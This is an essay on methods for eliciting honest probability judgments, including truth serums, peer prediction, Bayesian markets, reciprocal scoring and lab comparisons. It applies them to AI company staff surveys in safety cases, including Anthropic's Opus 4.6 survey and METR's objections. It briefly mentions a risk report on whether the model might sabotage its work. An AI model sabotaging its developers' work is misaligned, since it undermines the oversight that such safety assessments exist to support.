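Suppose 100 employees say whether the model, without its safeguards, would have had more than a 5% chance of causing a disaster. At the start, they all think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of them will say yes. An employee who decides that the answer is yes treats her own answer as evidence for the higher figure and gives it a 75% chance, so she predicts that 50% will say yes (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). An employee who decides that the answer is no gives the higher figure a one-in-three chance and predicts 33%.

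The score for an answer is

ln(share of people who gave it / average prediction of that share).

Prelec used the geometric average, so the average predictions for yes and no don't quite add up to 100%.

| Share who say yes | Average prediction for yes | Score for yes | Average prediction for no | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42.5% | 0.34 | 56.1% | −0.34 |
| 20% | 36.1% | −0.59 | 62.9% | 0.24 |

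An employee who believes yes gives the first row a 75% chance. She expects to score about 0.11 if she says yes and −0.19 if she says no. An employee who believes no expects to score 0.05 if she says no and −0.28 if she says yes. Each expects to score higher by answering honestly, because she thinks colleagues who disagree with her will underestimate how common her view is.

A second part of the score uses a logarithmic rule to reward accurate predictions of how many people give each answer. If 60% say yes, a prediction of 50% scores −0.02 and a prediction of 33% scores −0.15. The serum also works with more than two answers, so a company could offer ranges such as "below 1%" and "1% to 5%" to collect rough probabilities.

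Prelec's proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how people will answer, which economists call a common prior. It also assumes that people who give the same answer make the same predictions, and that there are enough respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the serum to language models, points out that the number needed depends on the prior, which the scorer doesn't know. With only three respondents, honesty is not the best strategy under some priors. Anthropic would not have known whether the sixteen people it surveyed about Opus 4.6 were enough.

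The incentive also weakens if people already know how common each answer is. Suppose the company publishes the results every quarter, and everyone is sure that either 58% or 62% will say yes next time. An employee whose honest answer is yes then predicts 60.07%, and one whose honest answer is no predicts 59.90%. Because these predictions are so close, lying barely lowers an employee's expected score.

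*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) notes that tests of whether the serum makes people more honest have had mixed results. Large online experiments in 2017 found that it did, but a later attempt to replicate a positive result with opinion ratings found no significant difference between using the serum and paying nothing for honesty. One reason may be that few people understand the formula. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021) calls most methods for unverifiable answers "extraordinarily difficult to fathom". Most researchers who have used the serum have not explained the payments to respondents, who had to trust that honesty pays.

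### Peer prediction

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), the scorer makes the predictions so that respondents don't have to. The paper's example is about product reviews, but the same numbers could describe reviewers who each spend a week attacking a model's safeguards. Strong safeguards hold in 85% of these tests and weak ones in 45%, and everyone starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely.

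A reviewer who breaks through the safeguards still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next reviewer will report that they held. If the company paid her for agreeing with the next report, she would say they held. Instead, the company uses her report to forecast the next one. It forecasts a 54% chance that the next reviewer will say the safeguards held if she says they failed, and a 71% chance if she says they held. It then pays her according to the logarithmic score of that forecast. She expects a score of −0.69 if she is honest and −0.75 if she lies. The company can adjust the payments to make the work worthwhile for her.

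The company has to know the prior to calculate the forecasts. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating it from past reviews, which might work for a test that a company repeats on every model, but there are no past reviews of an unprecedented disaster.

Honesty is also the best strategy only if the other reviewers are honest. If they all say the safeguards held, whatever they find, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34. If they are all honest, they average −0.63, so they would score higher by agreeing to ignore their findings. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because no reviewer gains by being the only one to change her answer.

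*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, describes a different failure. One method tried to use peer prediction to get honest grades, but scored graders against a figure independent of anything they had observed. Its internal reviewer rejected this because such a score can't reward honesty. A company would make the same mistake if it scored a biologist's report on weapons risks against a colleague's report on an unrelated fault.

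### Bayesian markets

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the formulas with a simple trade. Suppose the 100 employees answer the same question about the model, and a token will be worth $1 for each percentage point of staff who say yes. The company draws a price between $0 and $100 at random. People who said yes may buy a token at that price, and people who said no may sell one. The company takes the other side of these trades only if most of the yes group want to buy and most of the no group want to sell.

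Employees who believe yes expect the token to be worth $50, and those who believe no expect it to be worth $33. If the price is $40, both groups expect to profit from trading. If it is $60, the yes group doesn't want to buy, so the company cancels all trades. Trades therefore happen only between $33 and $50. An employee who believes yes but says no can only sell, and only at prices below the $50 she thinks the token is worth, so she can't expect to profit by lying. Answering honestly earns her an average of $1.39 over all possible prices.

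If everyone gives the same answer, nobody takes the other side of a trade, so nobody earns anything. This is an important advantage over peer prediction, where agreeing on an uninformative answer can pay more than answering honestly. Participants could still all swap the meanings of yes and no, but they would have to coordinate to do it.

Baillon's method also has a version for as few as four people, in which each person's token depends on three randomly chosen colleagues. A survey of sixteen would be large enough but would cover only one yes-or-no question. To place beliefs in four ranges, the company would have to split the sixteen into three groups and ask each group about a different range.

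Baillon suggests using these markets for questions about the distant future and about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. He recommends them for questions that take effort to answer but are not sensitive. They work less well if people suspect the company will use their answers against them, or expect others to lie strategically. He also advises against using them where people underestimate how many others privately depart from a social norm. A company could have this problem if many of its staff were worried about a model and each thought few others were.

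The money may also encourage people to find things out. *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2024) reports an experiment in which a similar market motivated people to acquire costly information.

The profits can also show when to distrust the majority. Suppose everyone thinks that 40% of staff will say yes if the model is dangerous and 10% if it isn't, with the two cases equally likely. Most people will say no either way. Employees who believe yes expect the token to be worth $34, and those who believe no expect $22, so only the first group will buy at a price in between. If 40% say yes, those buyers make a profit, which suggests that the minority is right. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) shows in theory that trusting the side that profits does better than trusting the majority, and illustrates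 this with data. In this example, the method works only if staff are right about how the share of yes answers depends on the danger.

### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters give numbers directly. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this with a Schelling point, an answer that people can converge on without communicating. If everyone expects the others to try to be accurate, the Schelling point is the most accurate answer.

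People can also converge on a worse answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever number they agree on, nobody gains by being the only one to change it. But if they know that one of them always does the modelling, and believe that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, the other two have to do it as well to win. The method therefore depends on recruiting people others trust to work hard.

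Karger and colleagues tested it in June 2021 on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 online participants to estimate ten quantities for 30 June, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and new COVID-19 cases in India. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. In the first, the five most accurate people each won $100. In the second, the prizes went to those who came closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters, people with top records in an earlier tournament. In the third, the researchers drew the winners by lottery. The table gives errors in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so a more negative figure means greater accuracy.

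| Group | People | Median error of best estimates | Median error over the full range | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For best estimates, reciprocal scoring did as well as paying for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery. Participants also said which values they thought more and less likely, and paying for accuracy did slightly better on this measure (p = 0.03). These results are good evidence that people will work as hard to predict a skilled panel as to predict the facts. But the questions were about quantities a few weeks in the future, and the panel was more skilled than the participants. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI disasters that would qualify them for such a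 panel.

Reciprocal scoring also doesn't reward people for reporting their own beliefs. An employee who thinks the risk of a disaster is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 5%, can expect the best score by reporting 5%. In a second study by Karger and colleagues, 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Anyone using the method to learn what staff think should therefore ask them separately for their own probabilities.

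In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed using reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 used it.

### When everyone is wrong together

All these payments depend only on people's answers. Suppose sixteen employees all think that a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is really 20%, they will each earn the same as if it were 2%. Comparing what people earn can sometimes identify a minority that is right, but only if there is one.

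Karger and colleagues' second study shows how this can happen to skilled people. In August 2020 they asked two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records to estimate US deaths from COVID-19 with and without various policies. The teams didn't communicate, but they ranked 13 policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. One pandemic isn't enough to show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, and the 2020 count was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts. But nobody could have told from the teams' close agreement that their forecast for 2021 was far too low.

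The theory behind reciprocal scoring assumes that each forecaster's information is unbiased and that their errors are independent, so that the errors cancel out when we average the forecasts. These assumptions fit the staff of a single company poorly. They see the same internal tests, hear the same arguments and own shares in the same company. People who thought the company's work too dangerous may have left or never applied.

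Suppose the errors of any two colleagues have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average of sixteen answers is then about 0.53 times the variance of a single answer (0.5 + 0.5/16). That is slightly worse than asking two people with independent errors, and the figure can't fall below 0.5 however many more colleagues the company asks.

People from other companies would help. If we ask four people at each of four companies, and errors at different companies have a correlation of 0.2, the figure is

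(1 + 3 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.2)/16 = 0.31,

which is about as good as three independent people. Adding more companies could reduce it to 0.2 at best, because some errors are common to the whole industry. Staff at rival companies often have similar training, read the same papers and would all benefit if AI turned out to be safe.

An experiment in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) illustrates this limit. Three AI models from different families had to settle whether the first budget bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three correctly worked out that the cuts would exceed that amount, but they answered no because no source confirmed that a bill had become law. The correct answer was yes. The models had not influenced each other, and because all three were wrong, no way of counting their votes could have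 corrected the mistake.

People outside the industry are less likely to share its errors, but paying staff to predict outsiders' answers creates another problem. Suppose an employee has seen a confidential test result that raises her estimate from 5% to 20%. If she expects the outsiders to say 5%, reciprocal scoring pays her to say 5% too, despite what she knows. Karger and colleagues propose using large teams to deal with private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that none of them will. But large teams don't help if the company keeps the result secret, because then no outsider can find it.

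The company would therefore have to show both groups the same evidence before asking them. If staff then say 2% and outsiders say 15%, at least one group is wrong, but the scores don't show which. Agreement between the two groups would be more reassuring than agreement among colleagues, but the outsiders would also have to be free to look for evidence that the company hadn't thought to give them.

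Asking people for their reasons would also help. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (2026), which proposes a way to reward experts for explaining their beliefs about hypotheses, argues that direct exchange of information is essential when a hypothesis is complex. *Tell Me Why* (2025) describes a mechanism in which reporting both beliefs and reasons truthfully is an equilibrium. Rewarding honest explanations doesn't make them correct, but people can often check a reason when they can't check the probability. If all sixteen employees say 2% because they assume that the company would notice a stolen model within a day, somebody can stage a theft and measure how long the company takes to notice.

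## Laboratory comparisons of elicitation methods

In theory, a company should get more honest answers from matching probabilities or a scoring rule than from a plain question, because a plain question offers no reward for honesty. Economists have tested this in experiments where they know the right answer or soon learn it. In some, they tell participants an exact probability (an "induced probability"), such as a 20% chance that the computer picked a red urn, and check whether participants report it. In others, participants say how likely they are to have answered a question correctly, or what another player will do, and the experimenters compare this with what happened. The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, so the results are only indirect evidence of how AI company staff would answer.

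### Confidence in one's own answers

*In search of good probability assessors* (Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud, 2016) compared the calibration and discrimination of confidence reports elicited with matching probabilities, a quadratic scoring rule and a plain question. Participants did a mental task and a perceptual task, and reported how confident they were in their answers. *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory* (Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud, 2014) gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment, run in Paris in 2009 with 113 students.

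In the perceptual task, a student saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and had to say which contained more dots. One circle always had 50. The researchers adjusted the number in the other to each student's ability, aiming for 71% correct answers at the middle of five levels of difficulty. Each student did 100 rounds using one elicitation method and got feedback after every round.

Students who got the plain question chose a number from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They earned 10 cents for each correct answer, however confident they said they were. Students under the quadratic rule chose from a list of lettered payment options. Option A paid 10 cents for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, which corresponds to a report of 100%. Option K paid 7.5 cents either way, which corresponds to 50%. Nobody told these students that the options were related to confidence.

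In the matching group, each student held a ticket that paid 10 cents if her answer was correct. She named the lowest chance of winning 10 cents for which she would give up the ticket. The computer then drew a chance between 40% and 100% and swapped the ticket for that chance if it was higher than the one she had named.

Massoni and colleagues used signal detection theory to work out how confident the students should have been. The theory treats a glance at the circles as a noisy measurement of the difference in their numbers of dots. Suppose a student gets a measurement that is four times as likely when the right circle has more dots as when the left one does. If she answers "right", her confidence should be 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The researchers estimated the noise in each student's perception from her success rate at each level of difficulty, then calculated how often an ideal observer with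 the same noise would report each level of confidence.

A student could report the right mix of high and low figures but give the high ones to her wrong answers, so the researchers also measured discrimination. This is the probability that she was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone whose confidence is unrelated to her success scores 0.5. One student scored 0.72, while an ideal observer with her eyesight would have scored 0.75.

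| | Matching | Plain question | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 38 | 35 |
| Reports of exactly 50% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 25.5% |
| Reports of 100% | 22.6% | 25.0% | 39.8% |
| Distance from the ideal spread of confidence (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Average shortfall in discrimination | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Correlation between actual and ideal discrimination | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

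Matching produced a spread of confidence significantly closer to the ideal than either other method did. Its advantage in discrimination is much less clear. On average, students in all three groups fell short of ideal discrimination by about the same amount. Matching was best at showing which students should discriminate well, but its correlation was not significantly higher than the plain question's.

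Students were overconfident under every method. Across all three groups, they were right 86.9% of the time when they reported 100% and 57.8% of the time when they reported 50%. Practice made little difference. Discrimination improved slightly between the first 50 rounds and the last 50, by a similar amount in each group, so the students may have become better judges of their own perception rather than learning how the payments worked.

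The quadratic rule did badly partly because so many students chose either a certain 7.5 cents or the riskiest option. Risk aversion could explain the first choice but not the second, which 39.8% chose when the theory predicted about 18%. Choosing the riskiest option too often cost students very little. A student who was right 87% of the time lost less than 0.2 cents a round by always choosing it instead of reporting exactly. Massoni and colleagues also suggest that students found it hard to translate their confidence into payments.

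In their own analysis, Hollard and colleagues found that matching gave the best discrimination, the quadratic rule reduced overconfidence, and the plain question also elicited accurate beliefs. They preferred matching overall because it did well on both calibration and discrimination and gave consistent results across tasks. *Subjective beliefs formation and elicitation rules*, an earlier version of the paper released in 2010, also favoured matching and reported that the plain question outperformed the quadratic rule.

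A method can reduce overconfidence without making any individual answer more reliable. Suppose a student says 50% in half the rounds and is right in 59% of them, and says 100% in the other half and is right in 87%. These rates are close to those in the experiment. Her average confidence is 75% and she is right 73% of the time, so she hardly seems overconfident. But a company that relied on one of her answers would be using a probability that is either 9 points too low or 13 points too high.

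The plain question might have done better if it had been designed better. Its scale was preset to 75%, and many students left it there. The instructions also let students either treat the figures as percentage chances or just use higher numbers when they felt more confident. Someone who just uses higher numbers when more confident can discriminate well but has no reason to be calibrated. A company can avoid both problems by giving staff an empty box and asking for a percentage chance.

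Matching has its own weakness when the question is about the respondent's performance. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli found in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* that people like betting on themselves, which led them to overstate their chances of doing well by 18%. Someone who thought she had a 50% chance would report 59%. If an engineer has the same preference when asked whether safeguards she built will hold, the company would infer a 41% chance of failure when she believes it is 50%. Someone who didn't work on the safeguards should be less prone to this.

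### Predicting what another player will do

In *Belief elicitation*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) compared a plain question with five incentivized methods, including scoring rules and probability matching. Participants played a simple two-player game and gave probabilities for what others would do. The researchers checked whether the probabilities added up correctly and how well they predicted both the participant's own choices and the other players' choices.

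Answers given for money predicted people's own behaviour better than answers to the plain question did. But they were no more accurate about the other players, and the probabilities came no closer to summing to 100%. According to the working-paper version, the five incentivized methods did not differ. Correcting the scoring-rule reports for risk aversion did bring their sums closer to 100%, which supports the idea that risk aversion distorts reports under those rules.

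A method can predict someone's behaviour better without being more accurate, possibly because a choice between bets involves more than belief. Suppose a player thinks there is a 30% chance that her partner will cooperate, but she dislikes unknown odds and acts as if it were 20%. A matching probability of 20% would predict her choices better than her honest answer of 30% to a plain question, but it would be no better as an estimate of what her partner will do. An economist who wants to explain how people play the game therefore has good reason to prefer the incentivized answer. A company that wants to know how likely an incident is needs accuracy, which incentive payments did not improve in this experiment.

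### When seeing the payments makes reports worse

The binarized scoring rule pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, so people's attitudes to risk shouldn't affect their answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it leads people to report truthfully in practice. They call a method behaviourally incentive compatible only if real people respond to its incentives as the theory predicts. As minimum conditions, they proposed that telling people about the incentives should make more of them report truthfully, and that most people who see only the incentives, without any question about beliefs, should choose the option that is best for them in theory.

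Students at the University of Pittsburgh learned the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one. They then reported how likely the red urn was, and could win $8. This table shows the payments and the overall chance of winning when the chance of the red urn is 80%.

| Report for red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance if red is 80% likely |
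|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting honestly gives the best overall chance of winning, but students saw only the two middle columns, which make a lower report look attractive. Changing the report from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 points if it is red. The student has to remember that red is four times as likely as blue, so the 5-point loss outweighs the 15-point gain. If she reports 70% anyway, her overall chance of winning falls by only one percentage point, or 8 cents on average.

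Everyone in the main groups learned that truthful reporting gave the best chance of winning. The groups differed in what else they saw about the payments. Danz and colleagues counted a report as false if it differed from the stated chance.

| What students saw | People | False reports, all chances | False reports when the chance was not 50% | Of these chances, reports moved towards 50% | Reports moved towards the nearer end of the scale |
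|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full payment figures | 60 | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full figures and a calculator | 59 | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| A description of the rule without figures | 60 | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Only that honesty was best | 60 | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |

(The remaining false reports lay on the far side of 50%.)

The students who saw the payment figures but had no calculator were the least truthful. Only 15% of them reported every chance correctly, compared with 50% of those who learned only that honesty was best. The average false report was about 17 percentage points from the correct answer. Some students deliberately kept their reports near 50% because that guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. One wrote, "When I felt daring, I would move my guesses a little bit".

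The calculator showed the overall chance of winning for each possible report, so students no longer had to combine the two columns themselves. It removed the bias towards 50% but left many false reports. Danz and colleagues compared the groups and estimated that about 38% of the false reports in the full-information group were due to the task itself, such as confusion about what to do. They attributed roughly 25% to failing to combine the chances and 37% to other features of the incentives. Students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported.

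Another group of 60 started without the figures but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A company that surveys its staff every quarter and publishes their winnings could also see false reports rise, even if it doesn't explain the formula at the start.

Danz and colleagues tested their second condition by asking 162 people to choose a row from the payment table without stating a probability. Participants knew that the red column would count with a 20% or 30% chance. When the chance was 20%, 50.6% chose a row closer to 50% than the best row and 19.8% chose one closer to zero, so at most about 30% chose the best row. Most people also missed the best row when the chance was 30%. These choices suggest that the problem is in the payments themselves and not just in the wording of the question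 about beliefs.

The ordinary quadratic rule, which pays in cash, had a similar problem. In an online test with 60 people in each group, 39.2% of reports about chances other than 50% were false when participants saw the payments, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded that the incentives in the most popular elicitation methods discourage truthful reporting.

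*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data from the 2022 experiments with further checks and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This makes an error in the original analysis unlikely. Since the report used the same students' answers, it can't show whether another group would behave the same way.

The students who were told only that honesty was best still had an incentive, because they could win $8 and knew that the truth gave them the best chance. The experiment therefore shows that it can be better to leave out the figures, not that paying people is worse than not paying them. Danz and colleagues find this solution uncomfortable, because the point of an incentive is that people respond to it. It also relies on people not looking for the figures, though only one of the 60 students asked for them afterwards.

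### Why the pull matters most for rare events

Someone who shifts their report ten points towards 50% will report a 40% risk as 50%, which would often make no difference to a decision. The same shift turns a report of 1% into 11%. The expected loss on an $8 prize is 8 cents in both cases.

Reporting a probability closer to 50% than one's true belief is also more tempting when the event is rare. Danz and colleagues give the example of someone who believes red has a 99% chance but reports 89%. Her chance of winning if the urn is blue rises from 2% to 21%, while her chance if it is red falls only from 99.99% to 98.79%. An employee who reports an 11% chance of an incident instead of 1% faces the same trade-off.

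The students' answers fit this pattern. Danz and colleagues modeled each report as a weighted average of the true chance and 50%. They estimated the weight on 50% to be about 0.15 when the true chance was 30% or 70%, and about 0.29 when it was 20% or 80%. Nobody in the experiment had to report a chance below 20%. If the weight stayed at 0.29 for rarer events, people who believed 1% would report 15.2% on average, and people who believed 3% would report 16.6%. A company could then hardly tell from the average whether its staff thought the risk was 1% or 3%.

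Taking the median of the answers would limit the error if fewer than half the staff misreported in the same direction. In the full-information group, 47% of the reports about chances other than 50% were exactly right, 36% erred towards 50% or past it, and 17% erred in the other direction, so the median error was zero. But among the people who chose from the bare payment table when the chance was 20%, slightly more than half moved towards 50%, which is enough to distort the median.

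Danz and colleagues suggest asking simpler questions when an exact figure isn't needed. For example, if a decision depends only on whether a belief is above 30%, experimenters can ask whether it is and offer a much larger reward for the right answer. A company that would delay a release if the risk were above 3% could likewise ask staff to make a single choice between two bets.

### Comparisons online

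Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule, a matching mechanism and a plain question. Participants again reported probabilities that the researchers had given them. Both incentivized methods took more time and effort than the plain question. The binarized rule also led to systematically larger errors, and the matching mechanism made reports less accurate too, though less so.

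People with better probabilistic reasoning made smaller errors under the matching mechanism, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by the research network that published the paper, participants who found matching more difficult often put in more effort, which made them more accurate. Extra effort didn't help those using the binarized rule, perhaps because studying its payments makes the pull towards 50% more obvious.

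Not every online experiment shows the harm as clearly. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) found similar average accuracy for induced probabilities under the same two mechanisms and a flat payment. The flat payment took the least time, and the matching mechanism was the hardest to understand. Neither study gives a company reason to expect a complicated payment to make people better at reporting a number they already know.

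### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments support the use of incentives. Hossain and Okui found that their binarized rule outperformed the cash quadratic rule. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found evidence that people behave as if they were risk-neutral when a quadratic rule pays them in chances of a prize. These results are compatible with those of Danz and colleagues, because paying in chances can remove the effect of risk aversion and still leave people confused by the payment table. A method can also be better than the cash quadratic rule without being better than a plain question.

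Danz and colleagues themselves list several studies in which incentivized methods did better than unincentivized ones, including a 2010 experiment by Simon Gächter and Elke Renner, in which participants decided how much to contribute to a shared pot, and a 2011 study of beliefs in groups by Stephanie Wang. *A penny for your thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), also cites both. But the list also includes Trautmann and van de Kuilen's experiment, where incentives helped to predict people's own behaviour but did not improve accuracy. Whether that experiment counts as evidence for paying people depends on which of these measures we care about.

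The type of task probably explains much of the rest. Someone who has just read that red has a 20% chance can't improve her answer by thinking harder, so a payment can only leave it unchanged or make it worse. Effort can improve predictions of how strangers will behave or what the oil price will be in three weeks, which may be why people in Karger and colleagues' forecasting experiment made smaller errors when they competed for accuracy prizes than when the researchers drew the winners by lottery. The accuracy prizes went to the most accurate people, so participants didn't have to study a payment table.

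Even on harder questions, though, payment figures can make answers somewhat less accurate. The Pittsburgh students also saw balls drawn from the urn and had to update their probabilities. Among students shown full payment figures, 33% of reports were more than 15 percentage points from the correct answer, compared with 25% to 28% in most other groups. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, these students reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, four times as often as students who hadn't seen the figures.

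Danz and colleagues found that answers also moved towards the middle when there was no stated probability to copy. They asked 147 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara how they thought they ranked in an adding contest between four people. Among students who hadn't seen the payment figures, men put their chance of coming first about 15 percentage points higher than women did, after allowing for performance. Among those who had seen the figures, the men's stated beliefs were less extreme, and the gap was only about 4 points and not statistically significant. If a company showed its staff a payment table, its safety researchers and product engineers might likewise report similar risks even if they privately disagreed.

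### What carries over to AI researchers

AI researchers are probably more numerate than the average online participant, which favours matching over the binarized rule. High numeracy reduced errors under matching, but it didn't reduce online participants' errors under the binarized rule. In Pittsburgh, students who did well on a test of careful reasoning misreported less only when they also had the calculator. Matching also did best in the dots experiment. However, Charness and colleagues conclude from their literature survey that complex methods can bias reports about as much as plain questions do.

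Leaving out the payment figures may not work as well with AI researchers as it did with undergraduates. An engineer who learns that a formula rewards honesty may want to see it, and can then easily calculate the table that misled the students. It is somewhat reassuring that students who read a description of the rule without figures, and so could have worked out the payments, did not have a significantly higher rate of false reports than students who knew only that honesty was best. If a company uses the binarized rule, it could describe the procedure, explain why honesty is best, and provide a calculator for anyone who wants to check.

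Most of these experiments test whether people will report a probability they already have. An employee asked about an unprecedented incident must first form one, and her errors in doing so may be much larger than any the payment causes. She also gets no feedback to correct them, and the Paris students were overconfident despite getting feedback 100 times. She may own shares or want to influence a release, whereas the participants had no outside stake in the dots or the urns.

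The dots experiment covered confidence in answers that were usually right, and the Pittsburgh experiment covered chances from 20% to 80%, so neither shows how well people report a 1% risk. A company could test this on its own staff by starting the survey with a few draws with known chances of 1%, 3% and 10%, using the same method as for the questions about incidents. If many people report 10% for a draw with a 1% chance, the company should use a different method. If they report the known chances correctly, the company can rule out confusion about the method, but it still won't know whether their beliefs about incidents are accurate.

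## Surveys of staff in AI companies' safety reports

AI companies have so far asked their staff direct questions, without paying them for accuracy. The Opus 4.6 survey is the best documented, because Anthropic showed METR the questions and METR published its criticisms.

### From sixteen answers to "very low"

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the employees who used its models most. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also recruited people from general research channels and infrastructure jobs. It explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use a model can't judge it well.

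The company asked the sixteen staff members whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. It didn't decide in advance how many people would have to say yes, but broadly expected "many affirmative responses" if a model had crossed the threshold.

| Answer | At first | After follow-up |
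|---|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months (below 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

Several of the five people who didn't choose "unlikely" had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that choice. For example, some thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

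The company called the case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold. As a precaution, it also prepared a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, though its policy required such a report only for models above the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February gives less space to these doubts. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". This conclusion depended heavily on the survey because the other evidence was weak. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, just above the score of 0.6 at which the company could no longer rule out that a model had the ability of an entry-level researcher. The company also estimated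 that its models were improving at a steady rate, but had low confidence in that estimate.

Concluding from the survey that the risk is "very low" requires three further steps. If the model can't replace an entry-level researcher, it can't automate AI research as a whole. If it can't automate AI research, it can't automate research in other dangerous fields. And if it can't do either, it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up research. METR thought AI research probably would be automated before other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this. It also objected that research could speed up dramatically without full automation. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the direction. An employee could truthfully answer that such a system couldn't replace a researcher because it didn't understand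 the company's priorities.

Even if we accept every step, an answer of "below 50%" doesn't rule out much. Suppose a model that could do the job would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the model has less than a 50% chance of being able to do the job, the risk is below 2.5%. An employee who thought the model had a 1% chance of being able to do it would put the risk at 0.05%, but the form didn't let her report that estimate.

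### METR's objections

The coarse options also make it impossible to calculate the sixteen respondents' average estimate. Eleven of the initial answers could have meant anything from 0% to 50%, and three could have meant anything from 50% to 100%. If we count the two "already possible" answers as 100%, the average was between 22% and 66%. After the follow-up, the average for the fifteen who answered was between 0% and 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

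METR's objections to the framing are easier to address, because more neutral wording would resolve them. METR also noticed that staff had answered a question about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out the word "modest". A staff member could think that modest improvements won't be enough but a large engineering effort would be, so the Risk Report slightly overstates what staff had ruled out.

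The follow-up is harder to judge. Suppose that 20 of 100 employees think a model qualifies and 80 think it doesn't, and that one in ten of each group misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. The company would get 26 yes answers, 18 from people who meant it and 8 from people who didn't. If it talks to those 26 and only corrects misunderstandings, the count falls to 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20 but still misses the two people who answered no by mistake. But if a third of the 18 back down because they feel they have to defend an awkward opinion, the count falls to 12. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations about Opus 4.6. The company could avoid the problem by asking all sixteen respondents the same clarifying question in writing.

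In the original version of its review, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it doesn't show how they would have answered the right question. METR dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

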